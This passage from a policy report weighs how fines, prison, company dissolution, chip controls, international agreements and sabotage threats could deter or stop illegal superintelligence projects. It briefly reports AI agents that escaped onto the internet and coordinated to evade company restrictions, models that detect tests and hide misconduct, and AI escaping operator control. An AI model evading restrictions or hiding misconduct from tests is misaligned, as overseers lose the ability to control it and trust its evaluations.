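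This suggests that the FACE Act had been deterring some people without changing their minds. But trespassing fell from 317 incidents to 273, and six blockades are too few to show much of a trend. The federation represents abortion providers and relies on their reports, so its counts also depend on how many clinics are open and how carefully they keep records. Some of the pardoned activists had been in prison, where they could not blockade clinics, so part of the change may be due to their release rather than to weaker deterrence.

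The table brings the field evidence together.

| Measure | What happened to offences | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Motorman | Risk of attacks fell | Deterrence, denial or both |
| Five other British measures | Risk rose after three, did not change after two | Some backlash |
| Israeli repression | No reduction in any period, increase in the Second Intifada | No deterrence, some backlash |
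| Demolishing the homes of attackers and suspects | Suicide attacks fell for a short time | Brief, local deterrence |
| Demolishing houses because of their location | Suicide attacks rose | Backlash |
| State and federal clinic laws | Offences rose | No deterrence, possible backlash |
| Weaker enforcement of the FACE Act | Blockades rose, trespassing fell | Possible earlier deterrence |

Benmelech and colleagues argue that punishment deters when it targets the guilty and backfires when it is indiscriminate. Their results fit this well, but the clinic laws punished only offenders and still did not reduce offences, so targeting probably helps but is not enough. For AI, it would be unwise to write a ban so vaguely that it also covered harmless research, because people who never wanted to build a superintelligence might come to oppose the law.

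Most employees of AI companies should be easier to deter than the people in these studies. Many militants lived among neighbours who shared their grievance, and could not escape the conflict by changing jobs. A machine-learning engineer who gives up frontier research can usually find other well-paid work and keep the same friends. The militants are a closer comparison for a founder surrounded by admirers who would treat a criminal conviction as proof of courage.

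### Technologists who acted on principle

Scientists and programmers who broke the rules for a cause resemble AI developers more closely. Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan, launched the website Sci-Hub in 2011 to give everyone free access to research papers that publishers charge for. She believes scientific knowledge should belong to everyone, and she has made little money from the site.

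The publisher Elsevier sued Alexandra Elbakyan, the founder of Sci-Hub, in New York. The court ordered Sci-Hub to stop in 2015 and awarded Elsevier $15 million in 2017. Another American court awarded the American Chemical Society $4.8 million later that year. Elbakyan lived outside the United States, so in practice the courts could not reach her or collect the money. She did not pay and kept the site running, moving it to a new web address when it lost one.

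Damages of almost $20 million had not made Elbakyan stop running Sci-Hub, but a later case in India slowed the project for years. Elsevier and two other publishers sued there in 2020, and she largely stopped adding new papers while the case continued because she hoped the court would declare Sci-Hub lawful. In 2025 the court ordered Indian internet providers to block the site. An AI developer would find it much harder to ignore a foreign court, because training a frontier model takes a large staff and a building full of expensive chips.

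The gene-editing scientist He Jiankui had more of what a salaried developer stands to lose, including a university post, a family and companies with outside investors. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this, but no law set a clear criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It found that he had forged ethics documents and acted for fame and profit, so conviction was at most part of his motive.

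The project stopped. His university dismissed him, and he could not continue the work from prison. After his release in 2022 he opened a new laboratory, and in 2023 he proposed editing human embryos again, this time to protect people against Alzheimer's disease. But he said he would follow the rules and would not use the embryos to start a pregnancy. By then, China had made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. He has said that he moved too quickly, but also that he is proud of what he did.

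The threat he faced in 2018 was vague, though his case is often described as a failure of deterrence. After the threat became clear and he had been to prison, he seems to have changed his conduct while still believing in the work, which is roughly what deterrence is supposed to achieve. But the change came too late to prevent the births, and a superintelligence project might leave no opportunity to deter a second attempt.

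In May 2013 Cody Wilson, an American gun-rights activist, published plans for a pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. The State Department warned him within days that he might have broken export law, and he took the files down and later sued the government. People had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times before he removed them. A developer who published the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) could obey an order to remove them just as promptly, and the model would still be in circulation.

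### Why famous cases understate deterrence

Elbakyan, He and Wilson are famous because they went ahead. Someone who decides against breaking the law for fear of prison rarely makes the news. This creates a selection problem, because the known cases are mostly ones in which threats failed.

Studying only the people who defied a threat cannot show how well it deterred others. Suppose ten scientists create gene-edited babies despite the threat of prison. If 1,000 scientists had wanted to do so, the threat was 99 percent effective, but if only those ten had wanted to, it was useless.

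It is only occasionally possible to identify someone who was deterred. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too, but would wait for official approval. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and Rebrikov has not announced any such births. He is much less well known than He Jiankui, who went ahead. Similarly, Benmelech and colleagues report that Israeli officials believed house demolitions worked but admitted they could not know how many attackers the policy had deterred. As evidence, the officials cited relatives who had contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save their home.

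Studies that count every offence partly avoid this problem, because deterrence shows up in them as fewer offences. That is a good reason to give the studies of house demolitions and clinic laws more weight than the stories of individual rebels. But most of these studies began when a conflict was already under way, and the people easiest to deter might have dropped out long before.

The bias can also make deterrence look more effective than it is, because offenders who are never caught go unseen, just as people who were deterred do. The world learned about the gene-edited twins largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition for them. A developer who cared only about the result might keep a project secret until it was finished, and would then not be counted among the people the law had failed to deter.

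Because of the selection problem, ordinary AI researchers may be easier to deter than they appear. Those who would quit or turn down a job because of a ban have no reason to announce it, and they may greatly outnumber the few who publicly say they would defy it. If a government banned the training of superintelligence, it could learn more about deterrence from resignations, refused job offers and abandoned funding rounds than from the people it prosecuted. But it would still have to find the developers who carried on, since even one might cause a catastrophe.

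## Whether prison and the dissolution of companies deter where fines do not

A fine can take only what a developer owns, and someone who has lost everything can still go back to work. Prison takes years of their life and, while they are inside, most of their ability to continue the project. Dissolution takes the organisation, including its contracts, computers and hold on its staff. A founder with too few assets to pay a fine can still lose all of this. Insurers and shareholders can also bear much of the cost of a fine, whereas founders must serve prison sentences themselves.

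Prison takes away time that committed developers could have spent on the cause, which some of them value more than their comfort. Suppose a successionist gives an illegal project a 20 percent chance of success and expects 20 years in prison if it fails. They also see a 30 percent chance that the public will change its mind within ten years and let them build the same system lawfully. A failed attempt would keep them in prison throughout those ten years, so they should wait even if they care only about the successor. But if the ban looks permanent, waiting offers them no chance of success, however long the prison sentence is.

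The founder and engineers of a dissolved company keep their knowledge, so they could start another company unless a court also bars them from the field. Someone must take charge of the model too, because courts usually sell a dissolved company's property to pay its creditors, and a dangerous model would go to the highest bidder.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would use both prison and the dissolution of companies as penalties. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment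 of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The ban would cover much more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

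The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning any system trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build such systems and its approval to release them.

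Individuals who break the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer who knew that a system might well have a forbidden trait and went ahead anyway could be guilty without having wanted the system to have it.

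Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties are harsher in at least one respect, since federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority. The offences also differ in a way that matters for deterrence, because anyone who builds an atomic bomb knows what it is, whereas AI developers often discover what a system can do only after training it.

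The sponsors present the bill as a way to make companies keep their promises. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and that OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments in 2025. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

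The bill is unlikely to become law soon. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The week the bill was released, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to act on superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the proposal mainly as a sign that Sanders believes voters want much more aggressive AI policy.

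Since then, attention has moved to narrower bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. On 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill that would temporarily ban it, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" on the same subject for the next Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. The original bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

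### Whom these penalties would reach

A law like this should easily deter most developers who think the risk of extinction is negligible. They want a career and useful products, and 20 years in prison would deprive them of both. They might believe that their system has none of the forbidden traits, but the penalty for recklessness gives them a strong reason to check. Developers who build only to keep worse people from building first might even welcome the law if it also stops their rivals.

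Prison is a much weaker threat to someone who accepts a chance of extinction for an enormous good. The gambler in the earlier example has 40 years left to live and believes a superintelligence would give them an even chance of 1,000 healthy years, so finishing it is worth 500 expected years to them. If the police stop them first, they spend 20 years in prison and have 20 years of freedom left. By their own arithmetic, they should try whenever their chance of finishing is above about 4 percent. A life sentence would raise that figure only to 8 percent. The law most needs to stop the few people who would stake their freedom on this calculation.

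Successionists can accept having no place in the future, so they may also be willing to spend two decades in prison for a better universe. Losing the company would probably worry them more, because it could end the project. But a successionist does not need to finish the project personally. If colleagues could continue it elsewhere, arresting the founder would only end the founder's own part in it.

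Someone who wants humanity destroyed expects to die if they succeed, so they don't expect to go to prison for it. Imprisoning them would still protect everyone else, but only if the police found them before they finished.

Some people might welcome punishment. In 2014 Megan Rice, an 84-year-old Catholic nun, faced sentencing for breaking into a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee to protest against the bomb. She asked for no leniency and said that life in prison would be a gift. The judge gave her just under three years. An AI founder who saw a trial as a chance to inspire followers might feel the same way, and a 20-year sentence would serve that purpose better than a short one. But Rice wanted to bear witness, which she could do from prison, whereas the founder would still need somebody to build superintelligence. Dissolving the company and seizing its computers would therefore hurt the founder's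 cause even if prison did not.

Other founders might expect to succeed before trial. Suppose a founder sees an 80 percent chance of finishing before a verdict and thinks that nobody could imprison them afterwards. If prosecutors win half of the cases that reach a verdict, the founder faces a 10 percent chance of prison, and a 20-year sentence becomes an expected two years. An early arrest would be more effective, because American federal judges can hold defendants before trial when no other measure would keep the public safe. The founder could then lose access to the project within days, though the staff could continue without them unless a court also stopped the project.

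### Why certainty matters more than severity

*Criminal Deterrence* (2017), a later review by Chalfin and McCrary, supports Nagin's conclusion that certainty deters more than severity. They found considerable evidence that more police and better lawful jobs reduce crime, and far less evidence that harsher sentences do. The finding about jobs is encouraging for AI, since engineers who give up frontier work can usually find other good jobs.

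In 2005, Denmark began adding many more of the people charged with crimes to its DNA database. This made them easier to catch if they reoffended but did not change the punishments, so it provided an unusually clear test of whether a higher chance of being caught deters crime. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anker, Doleac and Landersø found that registration reduced reoffending in the following year by up to 42 percent.

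Severity can matter too, at least when the threat is personal and precise. In 2006, Italy released thousands of prisoners early on the condition that anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (2009), found that each additional month left on a former prisoner's old sentence reduced reoffending by about 1.3 percent. These people had at most three years left to serve, so the result is little evidence about whether 20 years deters more than ten.

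Longer prison sentences may not deter much more than shorter ones, because people care less about the distant future. The table converts each sentence into the number of years that would feel equally bad if every year felt as bad as the first, depending on how quickly the person's concern for the future fades.

| How much less each year counts than the one before | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
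|---|---|---|---|
| No less | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 percent less | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 percent less | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

For someone in the middle row, doubling a ten-year sentence makes it only about a third worse, but doubling the chance of serving it makes the threat twice as bad. A developer who expects superintelligence to transform the world within a few years could easily belong in the bottom row, where the second decade adds almost nothing to the threat.

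The people in the Danish and Italian studies were mostly ordinary offenders, and nobody has run a comparable test on people who think their crime is a duty. The certainty of being caught should still matter to committed developers, because if the police are almost sure to find the project while it is under way, the developers must expect to lose the project as well as their freedom.

### Proving what a system can do

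A law that defines the offence by a system's capabilities makes conviction less certain. Prosecutors would have to show that the system matched human abilities across a "broad range" of tasks, and it is not obvious which humans or how many tasks should count. If the system fell short, they could argue that someone could easily modify it to meet the definition, but the trial would then become a dispute between experts about a modification nobody had tried. To convict an individual, prosecutors would also have to prove what that person knew or ignored.

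Developers may not know how their systems will behave. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. A jury might reasonably hesitate to send an engineer to prison for failing to foresee such behavior.

The precursor traits create the opposite problem, because they may already be widespread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason notes that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, every leading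 developer would be breaking the law the day it took effect. Prosecutors could not imprison them all and would have to choose, so a developer's chance of prison would depend heavily on who was in office. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

The limit on computation is far easier to enforce. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a chip that many laboratories used in the mid-2020s, need about a month to perform 10^25 operations. Work on that scale leaves evidence in the form of invoices, electricity bills and many witnesses.

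Suppose investigators find 90 percent of illegal projects, prosecutors can prove a forbidden capability in 60 percent of those, and juries find the founder reckless in 70 percent of the remaining cases. The chance of prison is then about 38 percent. If the offence is instead exceeding the limit on computation, the last two figures might rise to 95 and 90 percent, and the chance of prison to 77 percent. The expected sentence doubles even though the maximum stays the same. The limit would prohibit some harmless systems, but developers would know what the limit was.

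### Yudkowsky's case for lawful and universal force

Predictability is central to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known advocates of banning superintelligence. He accepts that every law ultimately rests on force. Armed officers, for example, eventually come for people who refuse to pay their taxes. But in a well-run state this force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so anyone can avoid it by paying what they owe. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban on superintelligence to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

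The force must also be universal. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so banning it in one city or country would not protect anyone there. Stopping one company would not help either, because its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he tried to close it down. Individual researchers are also replaceable, since a colleague would make the same discovery a few months later. Shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death without saving anyone.

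Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to reject private violence against AI companies. He argues that such attacks would be wrong, would frighten the public and would not prevent extinction even if they succeeded. He thinks an international agreement could instead prevent extinction by gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of supervised data centres. Governments would enforce the agreement by military means if diplomacy failed.

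The argument about replacement also implies that a government would achieve little by imprisoning one famous founder as an example. A general law avoids this problem within the country, because any successor faces the same sentence. Dissolving the company also helps, because no new chief executive can then take it over. But the replacement argument assumes that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, or who expects safety research to benefit from a delay, has more reason to value a national law that only slows development.

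The Sanders bill only partly meets Yudkowsky's standard that the line be "drawn sharply and conservatively". Its limit of 10^25 operations is both sharp and conservative. Its ban on any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is conservative but not sharp, and people cannot reliably avoid a punishment if they cannot tell what triggers it. Testing for capabilities may also become harder, because the latest models usually detect tests and may hide misconduct, whereas counting chips does not depend on a model's behaviour.

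Even predictable force deters only people who care about avoiding it. Yudkowsky thinks that AI company founders "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", which suggests that many would not stop voluntarily. Supervising AI chips would still work on them, because it does not depend on their fear of prison.

### Flight, secrecy and sincere disagreement

Critics say that a national ban would simply move the work abroad. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the ban itself, calling it "a profound mistake" that would hold back medical and scientific research and keep prices higher for families (ITIF, 2026).

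The bill addresses the risk that developers will move abroad by making international agreements and export controls part of American policy. A founder who emigrated would also have to persuade staff to follow and find a new supply of chips, which could take years. But many extradition treaties apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries, so a founder who reached a country without a ban might avoid extradition. The most committed developers would be the most willing to move. The objection is right that one country's prison sentences cannot stop every developer, but they could delay the work and stop people who would rather stay at home.

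Severe penalties may also encourage secrecy, although large AI projects are hard to hide. If owning a model with a forbidden trait can mean prison, a company has a reason not to test for that trait, and engineers who find it have a reason to keep quiet. Long sentences can also remove the incentive to stop. A developer who already faces 20 years for a model that deceives people risks little more by building a superintelligence. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by sparing companies that promptly report a dangerous trait and by keeping the longest sentences for the worst offences.

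The last objection is that such a law would imprison people for a sincere moral disagreement. A successionist might have thought carefully about the value of future minds, and the law would not punish them for reaching a conclusion that most voters dislike. They could still publish it, argue for it and campaign to repeal the ban. Conscientious objectors usually ask the state not to make them do something they think is wrong, whereas a successionist developer wants to expose billions of people to a risk they never accepted. American courts have long ordered blood transfusions for children over their parents' sincere religious objections, because the parents' belief does not entitle them to risk the child's life. The objection has more force against the ban on possessing or funding systems with precursor traits, which could send people to prison for work that endangers nobody.

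## Making the project likely to fail

A founder might accept prison for building a superintelligence, but probably not for a half-trained model that the police shut down. The prison sentence would be the same in both cases, but the moral gain comes only if the project succeeds. Deterrence by denial can therefore stop some people whom punishment cannot, because making success less likely reduces what committed developers can hope to gain, even if they care little about money or freedom.

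### The rule with a chance of success

The calculation for fines assumed that the project would succeed. If s is the developer's own estimate of the chance of success, they go ahead when

s × (B + M) > p × c × F

The left side is the developer's expected gain and the right side is the expected fine. In the earlier example, success is worth $1.05 billion to the developer, who can pay at most $300 million, even with an insurer's help. If the authorities are sure to catch the developer and collect the $300 million, the developer should give up once s falls below about 29 percent (300 divided by 1,050). If the chance of detection is only 50 percent, s has to fall below about 14 percent.

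Some developers expect success to put them beyond the reach of any court, so they would expect punishment only if they failed. For them, the two figures drop to about 22 and 12.5 percent.

Halving the chance of success deters a developer as much as doubling the fine. But the chance of success can be lowered further even when the fine already takes everything the developer owns. The table shows how low that chance must be to deter developers who can each pay $300 million but value success differently.

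| Value of success to the developer | Deterred below (certain detection) | Deterred below (50% detection) |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million | 86% | 43% |
| $1.05 billion | 29% | 14% |
| $10 billion | 3% | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.03% | 0.015% |
| Unlimited | Never | Never |

An unlimited gain multiplied by any chance above zero is still unlimited, so it outweighs any fine. A developer who values success this much will try even at odds of one in a billion, unless they expect a better chance later and failing now would ruin it. Otherwise, the only way to stop them is to make success impossible. Few people, if any, have values this extreme, but a developer in the $1 trillion row would be almost as hard to deter.

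Denial can deter a developer without any fine, because a failed attempt is expensive. Suppose the developer must put $100 million of their own money into the project and will get it back only if they succeed. Even if nobody would punish them, they should stay out if they think the chance of success is below about 9 percent.

What counts as success depends on the developer's conviction. Evidence that a system is misaligned lowers the chance of success only for developers who need it to work as intended, while a barrier that stops anyone from finishing the system lowers it for all of them.

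### Where deterrence ends and prevention begins

The same barrier can deter one developer and prevent another from succeeding. Suppose governments guard the supply of chips so well that an illegal project has a 5 percent chance of success. Those odds deter the developer who values success at $1.05 billion. A developer who values it at $1 trillion tries anyway, but the barrier stops them 95 times out of 100.

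Deterrence depends on how strong developers think the barrier is, but its actual strength determines whether those who go ahead succeed. An overconfident founder who sees a 60 percent chance of success when the true chance is 2 percent will go ahead and almost certainly fail. If the government exaggerates the barrier and the true chance is 60 percent, cautious developers may stay away, but anyone who tries anyway will probably succeed. Since committed founders may be unusually optimistic about their own projects, a government worried about extinction should care more about making the chance of success low than about making it look low.

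A 5 percent chance of success is low enough to deter many people but much too high to reliably prevent anyone from succeeding. If ten undeterred developers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a success rate of about 0.1 percent per attempt. Failed developers must also lose the means to try again, because someone who can make 14 independent attempts at 5 percent each has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

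### Controlling chips and data centres

Governments could make an illegal project fail mainly because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a few governments could make these chips very hard to get, even for a founder willing to pay any price.

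Governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

Chips could enforce some of the limits automatically. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose chips that check which country they are in and shut down if smuggled abroad. Chips could also need regular permission to keep working, or connect only to chips in an approved group. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these features to be perfectly secure. Scher and colleagues think versions able to withstand a hostile government would take another two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to be on site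 until then.

Officials may also need to halt a training run that has already started. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American authorities could not cut a data centre's electricity both quickly and lawfully, even if an AI system had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, data centres that lost their connection to the grid kept running on backup power. A founder expecting a raid could presumably install extra backup capacity.

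Cutting the power once might only delay the project, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest copy when the power returns. To end the project, officials would have to take the chips and every saved copy.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft of an international agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft limits the computation used in training. The last column of the table shows how long the training would take on 16 H100s, the largest group of chips that anyone could own without supervision.

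| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders bill, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low to allow for better training methods.

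Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners of larger groups of chips would have 120 days to move them to declared sites, where inspectors would monitor them continuously with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The coalition's technical body could also order a pause in any approved run that showed worrying abilities.

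Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find secret projects, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. If the coalition's council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. However, the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each inspection, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and letting any member act on credible evidence without a council vote.

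Those actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and they would have to end any such action once the threat was gone. Scher and colleagues want force to be available so that the agreement holds even against people who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial.

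Threats may not change the minds of developers who act out of conviction, but destroying their chips would stop them. Gathering chips in known places helps with prevention by making them easier to disable. It also helps with deterrence because, as Scher and colleagues point out, developers who expect their chips to be disabled have less reason to start.

The agreement's greatest weakness is that neither country is close to signing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large data centres. A country could also withdraw with a year's notice, though it would have to give up its large groups of chips. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite United Nations sanctions.

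### Threats of sabotage between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear of sabotage could hold governments back without a treaty. A government whose rival is close to building a superintelligence has two reasons to interfere. The rival may use the system to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system, and then everyone may die. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect powerful states to disable any project that seems to threaten their survival, and each state to hold back because it knows the others would do this. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

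Sabotage would start with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, a state might move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

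MAIM could reach a committed founder indirectly. A government that expects its rivals to attack a private project on its territory has a strong reason to shut it down first. But Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM works only if the most dangerous capabilities stay with "rational actors". In this report's terms, they propose deterrence for superpowers and prevention for everyone else. They would limit what terrorists and small pariah states can do, instead of trying to influence what those groups want, because they are less predictable.

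MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds problems with all of them.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build a superintelligence without crossing a red line | Automated AI research, the suggested red line, might produce one before anybody can react |
| Rivals can see when someone crosses it | Progress is gradual and hard to judge from abroad |
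| Everyone knows where it is | The proposal does not define it precisely |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks could lead to a wider conflict |
| The threatened loss exceeds the gain | A delay may seem minor next to world dominance |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make its leaders reckless |

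The doubt about delay matters most for denial. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. The sample of games is small, but the result fits what happened in Iran.

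MIRI argues that if sabotage only delays a project, states would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This would replace denial with punishment and make war more likely. MIRI would prefer red lines that states reach much earlier and can monitor more easily, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, by most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to intervene. But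 rivals would have to notice that the research had begun, and *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a state loses its project whether it stops the project itself or rivals sabotage it. If failing is no worse than never trying, even a small chance of success is worth taking, and only the cost of the attempt can deter the state. Suppose a government values superintelligence at $10 trillion and has to spend $500 billion to pursue it. It should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of success is below 5 percent.

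Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that pursues superintelligence "at all costs". That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would know that it was hostile and could consider stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would persist if it expected such a response. Their argument shows that threats could slow a determined government and raise its costs, but their case that threats would deter one rests on their judgement of how governments behave.

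Even this limited effect requires projects to remain easy to attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that the standoff is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Both are probably easy while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence to a race but warn that if projects become resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will remain, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

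### Governments that believe in the project

A government can be as committed to superintelligence as any founder, and it has an army to protect its data centres. It might believe the system is safe, or accept the risk because losing to a rival seems worse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the second attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think it could lead officials to accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American atomic bomb project, set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

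*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how such beliefs affect two competing states. Each can pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause out of self-interest if they think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race, and both race if neither thinks so. In one version, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

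In the model, a government's decision depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, not on how bad it would really be. A simpler calculation shows how much its estimate of the risk matters too. Suppose racing ends in either victory or catastrophe, and pausing gains the government nothing. If it believes the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, it will pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If it believes the risk is 1 percent, a catastrophe would have to be 99 times as bad.

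Roussel and colleagues think concern about superintelligence is growing, which makes a joint pause more plausible. The official American position remains less cautious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Trump administration's determination to win the AI race and the president's claim in September 2026 that the United States leads China and will continue to do so. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that American policy could provoke it to start.

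A government that considers superintelligence safe would probably regard sabotage as an ordinary act of aggression. It might retaliate, hide its next project or move it underground. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 partly because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Stopping the United States or China from building a superintelligence by force would risk nuclear war, and even a successful strike might only delay the project.

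It would be safer to build the means of prevention while both governments are still worried. Scher and colleagues mention several options that go beyond their main draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. They could make new chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or put important data centres in other countries that could seize them. A later president who believed in superintelligence would then have far fewer working chips. These arrangements would require extraordinary trust, and a country might secretly prepare a way around them, but they would not depend on future leaders being afraid.

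### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

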